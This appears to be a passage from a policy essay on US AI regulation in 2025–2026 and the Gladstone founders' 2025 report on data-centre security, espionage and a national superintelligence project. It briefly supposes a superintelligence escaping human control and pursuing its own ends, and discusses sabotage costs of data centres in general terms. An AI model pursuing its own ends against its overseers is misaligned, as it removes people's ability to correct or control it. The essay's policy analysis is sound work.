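Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order, and with it the reporting rule. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its own AI plan, which mainly aimed to remove regulation and build faster. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counted more than 100 policy directives in it. The plan took the opposite position to Gladstone's on open weights. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for open models and for giving researchers the computing power to work on them.

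There was still some overlap. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes support for model evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), which would both fit in Gladstone's third line. It also includes an instruction for officials to explore ways of verifying where AI chips are. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank that had promoted location verification, noted that the plan called only for exploration.

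The states were also moving away from Gladstone's approach to liability. The dispute over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, led later bills to focus on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that by mid-2025 the leading bills in California, New York and Michigan all required large developers to publish their safety and security plans.

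### Licensing without a law, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which removed them from public access. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it generally.

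The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework was "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the sequence of events supports this conclusion, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose access to the market is not free to refuse a request.

In practice this resembled the licensing agency in the 2024 plan, without most of its legal structure. Congress had not authorised it, the administration did not publish the framework it completed in August, and the think tank warned that a president could use this power to reward friends and punish enemies. Gladstone's version would have been based on a statute and would have let companies sue after an unjustified emergency order. Mowshowitz's worry about how governments regulate looks more justified after 2026 than it did in 2024.

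On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the companies agreed to four layers of checks, among them evaluation by outsiders and supervision by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it is not law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The executive order Trump signed the same day did even less to regulate the industry. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use.

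In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to support the accord, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The force is the closest equivalent to the task force in Gladstone's first line of effort.

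None of this shows that the 2024 plan influenced the administration. Biden's order had used a compute threshold before Gladstone finished writing the plan, and the 2026 measures followed Mythos and a series of safety failures at the labs. If anything, events supported Allen's view that only a shock would change the government's approach.

### The bills before Congress

Congress moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

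Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Gladstone's licensing proposal because it would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, though Gladstone also wanted approval before training. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to be tested even before internal use, and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

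The SAFE draft also comes closest to the ceiling on training. It would let the government limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or limit the "inputs" to developing them. Computing power is an input, so a regulator could presumably use this clause to cap it, although the draft sets no number. The clause could also cover progress from better algorithms, which a FLOP limit would miss.

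No federal law yet makes it a crime to train a model above a set amount of compute or to publish its weights. Hashim and colleagues thought delay was the SAFE draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

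## The 2025 report on data-centre security and a national superintelligence project

By late 2024, some people in Washington wanted the government to help build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Washington think tank SCSP proposed "moonshot" programmes on the same model in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. The idea had spread in Silicon Valley through *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence could well arrive by the end of the decade, and that the government would then want to take charge.

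The Harris brothers spent about a year working out what a national superintelligence project would need. In April, Harris and Harris (2025) described in *America's Superintelligence Project* what the United States would have to secure first. As Perrigo notes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they argued neither for nor against such a project. But they wrote that superintelligence must be built in and controlled from America, and that work on a secure site might have to start within months.

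### A year of interviews and a site visit

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and people who build data centres. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices. In November 2024 they visited a data centre that housed AI clusters for a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company. They went with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel whose job was to look at the building as an attacker would.

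The public version omits much of what they learned. Rows of asterisks replace sentences and sometimes whole paragraphs, and the brothers randomized their length so that nobody could guess the words. They said their sources had asked them to leave out details of attacks that would still work. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check some of the most alarming claims. The brothers told Perrigo that an unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House in the weeks before publication. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

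### The $20,000 attack

The report's best-known claim is that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The cost estimate came from a special forces operator with experience of similar operations, who thought destroying one key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker had the necessary parts. The recovery estimate came from the site's head of security, who told the brothers, "A year? Six months at least."

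This estimate is expert opinion, not the result of a test or a detailed costing. Harris and Harris themselves put the cost at $20,000 to $30,000 in the next paragraph of their report. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution later in 2025, the brothers spoke of a $10 billion facility. How long the outage lasts depends on the wait for replacement parts. Many of these were on back order for years, but the brothers accepted that a government could use special powers to shorten the wait considerably.

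Even so, their advice would survive a large error in the estimate, because they put the cost of the fix at only a few hundred thousand dollars. Suppose that it costs $300,000 and that a $2 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, so that six idle months waste $200 million. The fix is worth buying if the chance of such an attack over the site's life is greater than

300,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.15%

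or about one in 670. If the attack really cost $2 million, a hostile state could still easily afford it.

The brothers also told Perrigo about two real incidents at the data centres of top American technology companies, which they did not name. In one, attackers stole intellectual property. In the other, they unsuccessfully targeted a component whose loss would have shut the site for months. Greg Allen, who had doubted that the 2024 proposals were politically possible, was more supportive this time. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. His point supports the warning about theft more than the $20,000 estimate.

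### Parts, power and people

Even a well-guarded data centre would be vulnerable, because many of its parts come from China. Harris and Harris wrote that most electrical substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. The supply of AI chips also depends on Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, could produce millions a year in Arizona. But almost all of its capacity for packaging, which joins chips to memory and to one another, was in Taiwan, so an invasion could stop production even if the Arizona factory kept running.

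The brothers predicted that Chinese suppliers would start to delay parts bound for American data centres as China kept more for itself. They added that a clever government would never announce this, and that Americans would put the delays down to high demand. That makes the prediction very hard to test, since high demand does cause delays. As evidence of China's intentions, they cited a planned investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which the press usually reported as $137 billion. They preferred $275 billion, based on the yuan's purchasing power inside China. That figure is fair for local labour and buildings, but it overstates how many foreign chips China could buy.

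They thought regulation was the main obstacle on energy. New gas plants took five to seven years to set up, but could be ready in just over two if the government removed permitting and supply bottlenecks. They recommended choosing a site, exempting it from environmental rules and installing gas turbines, which could supply three to five gigawatts, enough for two to three million homes. They also wanted limits on lawsuits. Former counterintelligence and special operations personnel had told them that Chinese entities were secretly funding American environmental groups to tie up projects in court, usually without the groups' knowledge. The limits would also restrict lawsuits by residents with ordinary complaints about noise or pollution.

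The most sensitive findings are about staff. A senior researcher said that well over half of the researchers at the leading labs were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris wrote that China's security services pressure Chinese nationals through relatives and property in China, and sometimes do the same to American citizens of Chinese origin. They gave no estimate of how many lab employees this affects. They also told a story, which they had heard at least third-hand, about Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked when a power cut stopped them from making compulsory check-ins.

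They proposed intensive vetting and monitoring, along with a faster way to clear foreign researchers for secret work. Much of the burden would still fall on innocent people, and the labs could lose some of their best staff. Jeremie acknowledged the danger on The Cognitive Revolution, where he said such arguments can lead to measures like the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would have let someone access and copy the company's most valuable model. He said security staff and managers had known about them for months without fixing them. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated and that a board committee oversaw its security. The Harrises agreed that AI labs had improved somewhat, but thought they still could not withstand an attack by a determined state. The labs would almost certainly need new buildings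 to reach the highest level of protection on a scale that RAND researchers published in 2024.

The brothers concluded from this that, until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". That goes too far, because a thief can copy a model's weights but not the chips that run it. The brothers also wrote in the report that having more computing power could keep America ahead after a theft.

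### Owning, paying for and commanding a project

Harris and Harris thought the Department of Energy was the most likely home for a national project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including some officials, doubted that the government could run frontier AI work day to day. The brothers therefore proposed a partnership in which the labs would build the models and the government would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

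They proposed dividing the costs in much the same way. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, so Congress was unlikely to pay for everything. Private investors would keep funding more capable models and earn returns on any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for what investors had little reason to fund, including security and oversight.

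The project would build its data centres far from cities and involve intelligence agencies from the start of the design. It would also need offensive operations against rivals' AI programmes and spies. Since no security is perfect, the brothers wanted defences good enough to force an attacker to leave traces, so that the United States could identify the attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate.

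If the project succeeded, a handful of people would control the most powerful technology ever made. The brothers used nuclear command as a model. In some circumstances, commanders below the president can order a launch, subject to further checks, because waiting would take too long. A superintelligence project would likewise have to settle in advance which decisions a few people could make quickly and which needed approval from elected leaders. But the brothers left much of the design unresolved, including how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove a leader who has come under foreign influence. These are large gaps in the plan for a project that could give its leaders more power than any government has had.

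They wrote that nobody knows whether a superintelligence can be kept under control, and that the project would need independent experts with real authority over development.

They tried to reconcile that uncertainty with their fear of China by arguing that a long lead helps with both. A country two years ahead can pause for a year to work on safety and still finish first. They therefore argued that the United States should stop the theft that shortens its lead, slow China down, and only then push its own research forward. The argument depends on leaders being willing to use the lead for safety work. The brothers knew that a government might prefer to keep racing, and warned that continuing without a way to control the technology could create more problems than it solved. They also wanted better intelligence on China's progress, so that the United States would have the option of not building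 superintelligence at all.

### From licences to counterintelligence

The remedy had changed a great deal in fourteen months.

| Issue | 2024 action plan | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Training powerful models | Licences and a legal limit on computing power | No licences or fixed limit; the project halts if security, control or oversight is failing |
| China | A treaty, with an international agency to check compliance | No agreement until technology can verify it; active efforts to delay China's progress |
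| Chip exports | Joint controls with allies | Sales only to approved buyers, instead of bans on listed ones |
| Security at the labs | A legal duty, which a regulator enforces | Help from intelligence agencies, vetting of staff and new buildings |

The brothers still wanted protection for whistleblowers and stricter security requirements for the companies that run frontier models. But they now treated some regulation as an obstacle, and their view of treaties had moved close to that of their critic Zvi Mowshowitz, who had asked why China would sign one.

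Jeremie explained part of this change on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, saying that the new administration valued people who build things much more than it valued regulatory caution. He thought that people working on AI policy should have expected this, and recalled that some of them had told the brothers not to say "AGI" to officials.

Edouard described similar pressure in his 2025 forum comment. The 2024 plan was mostly written in 2023. He recalled that the resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction" and even "AGI" was "something to behold" then, and that pushing too hard became counterproductive. By 2025 whole government offices were talking openly about AGI, and he gave *Situational Awareness* most of the credit.

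So the brothers adjust their language to their audience, and their reports may not match exactly what they would say in private. But the pressure Edouard described can't explain the new remedy. By his account they were freer to talk about extinction in 2025, yet the word does not appear in the 2025 report, which treats loss of control largely as a danger to an American project.

Jeremie came closest to a full explanation in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, recorded on 11 February 2026. He said that two years earlier, around the time of the State Department report, he had not understood how much depended on physical infrastructure. He also argued that no country will slow its own labs while a rival is six or twelve months behind, so any serious plan has to deal with China first. The 2024 plan had put American rules first and a treaty later. His remarks suggest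 a real change of view, which also suited the new administration.

### The arms race, sabotage and Gladstone's business

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, read the 2025 report as a warning against the project it describes. He thought racing would make companies and governments more reckless and therefore more likely to lose control of AI. He also worried about how much surveillance and concentrated power the security measures would require. He preferred trying to rebuild trust with China, even if it was unlikely to work, because he thought Americans have much more in common with Chinese people than with any AI system.

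The brothers replied that the race had already begun and that China could not be trusted to keep an agreement. Labenz suggested that a lab leader who publicly gave up the race might persuade others to follow. Edouard doubted that this would work unless the leader also published frightening results from a new model, and Jeremie thought China would already have stolen the model by then. These are reasons why stopping the race would be hard, but they don't rule out that a national project would make it worse, and the brothers conceded that such a project would invite China to speed up.

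In 2026 Jeremie argued more generally against a treaty, saying that countries keep weapons treaties when they give up little by complying. Nuclear powers could reduce their arsenals because each kept enough to destroy the other side, and chemical weapons add little to what artillery can do. By the same reasoning, though, a treaty on superintelligence would become more plausible if both governments came to believe they could not control it. Edouard had said in 2025 that a superintelligence might give its owner little advantage, because it would pursue its own ends. Inspectors would still have to check compliance, and Jeremie did not think there was enough trust for that.

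Rivals might also sabotage the project. The experts the brothers consulted all agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much power to be hidden. The brothers cited the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop a theory in which great powers hold one another back by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. They replied that private labs would face the same attacks as they approached superintelligence, with weaker protection. That is probably true of a lab close to success, but a government project whose declared aim was lasting superiority would give China a reason to attack much earlier, and American operations to delay Chinese AI would give it another. The brothers accepted the risk of escalation and thought that waiting was riskier.

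Gladstone also has a commercial interest in official concern about AI. According to GZERO Media, its founders set it up to write such reports and brief officials. The 2025 report contains several offers of further briefings, often beside a redacted passage. In February 2026 Jeremie said he was preparing a review of the last quarter's AI developments for a customer he did not name. This interest does not make the findings false, and both brothers were writing about AI risk before they had a company that sold advice on it. But it is a reason to seek independent confirmation, which the redactions make difficult for anyone outside government.

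### Data-centre security in 2026

The brothers, who had already appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, continued to make their case on other shows. In Limitless' *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence*, they called energy the hidden battleground and argued that export controls alone would not be enough.

In the February 2026 interview, Labenz's co-host asked Jeremie what had changed in the ten months since the report. "Less than I might have hoped," he replied. He was most concerned about what he called one-way doors, choices made early in construction that nobody can reverse. For example, if someone working for a foreign state reviews a site's plans, no later spending can make them secret again. He said that avoiding such mistakes usually costs a small fraction of the budget, and that a company might do it simply to keep the option of running highly sensitive work there.

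He also told The Cognitive Revolution that buyers should look into the ownership of firms that offer to build data centres suspiciously fast. If a firm can get scarce Chinese parts when its competitors can't, the Chinese government may want those parts in American buildings. The firm might also just have good suppliers, so speed is only a reason to investigate. He wanted the power grid to have more backup capacity. He also wanted the US to be able to respond in kind to an attack on the grid, which he saw as a deterrent.

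Jeremie thought the labs would cooperate, because no company wants the public to learn that its data centre was compromised. A year earlier, he and Edouard had written that commercial incentives do not produce good enough security. These views are compatible, because a company that fears embarrassment has a reason to avoid a suspicious builder, but much less reason to pay for protection against a theft it might never discover.
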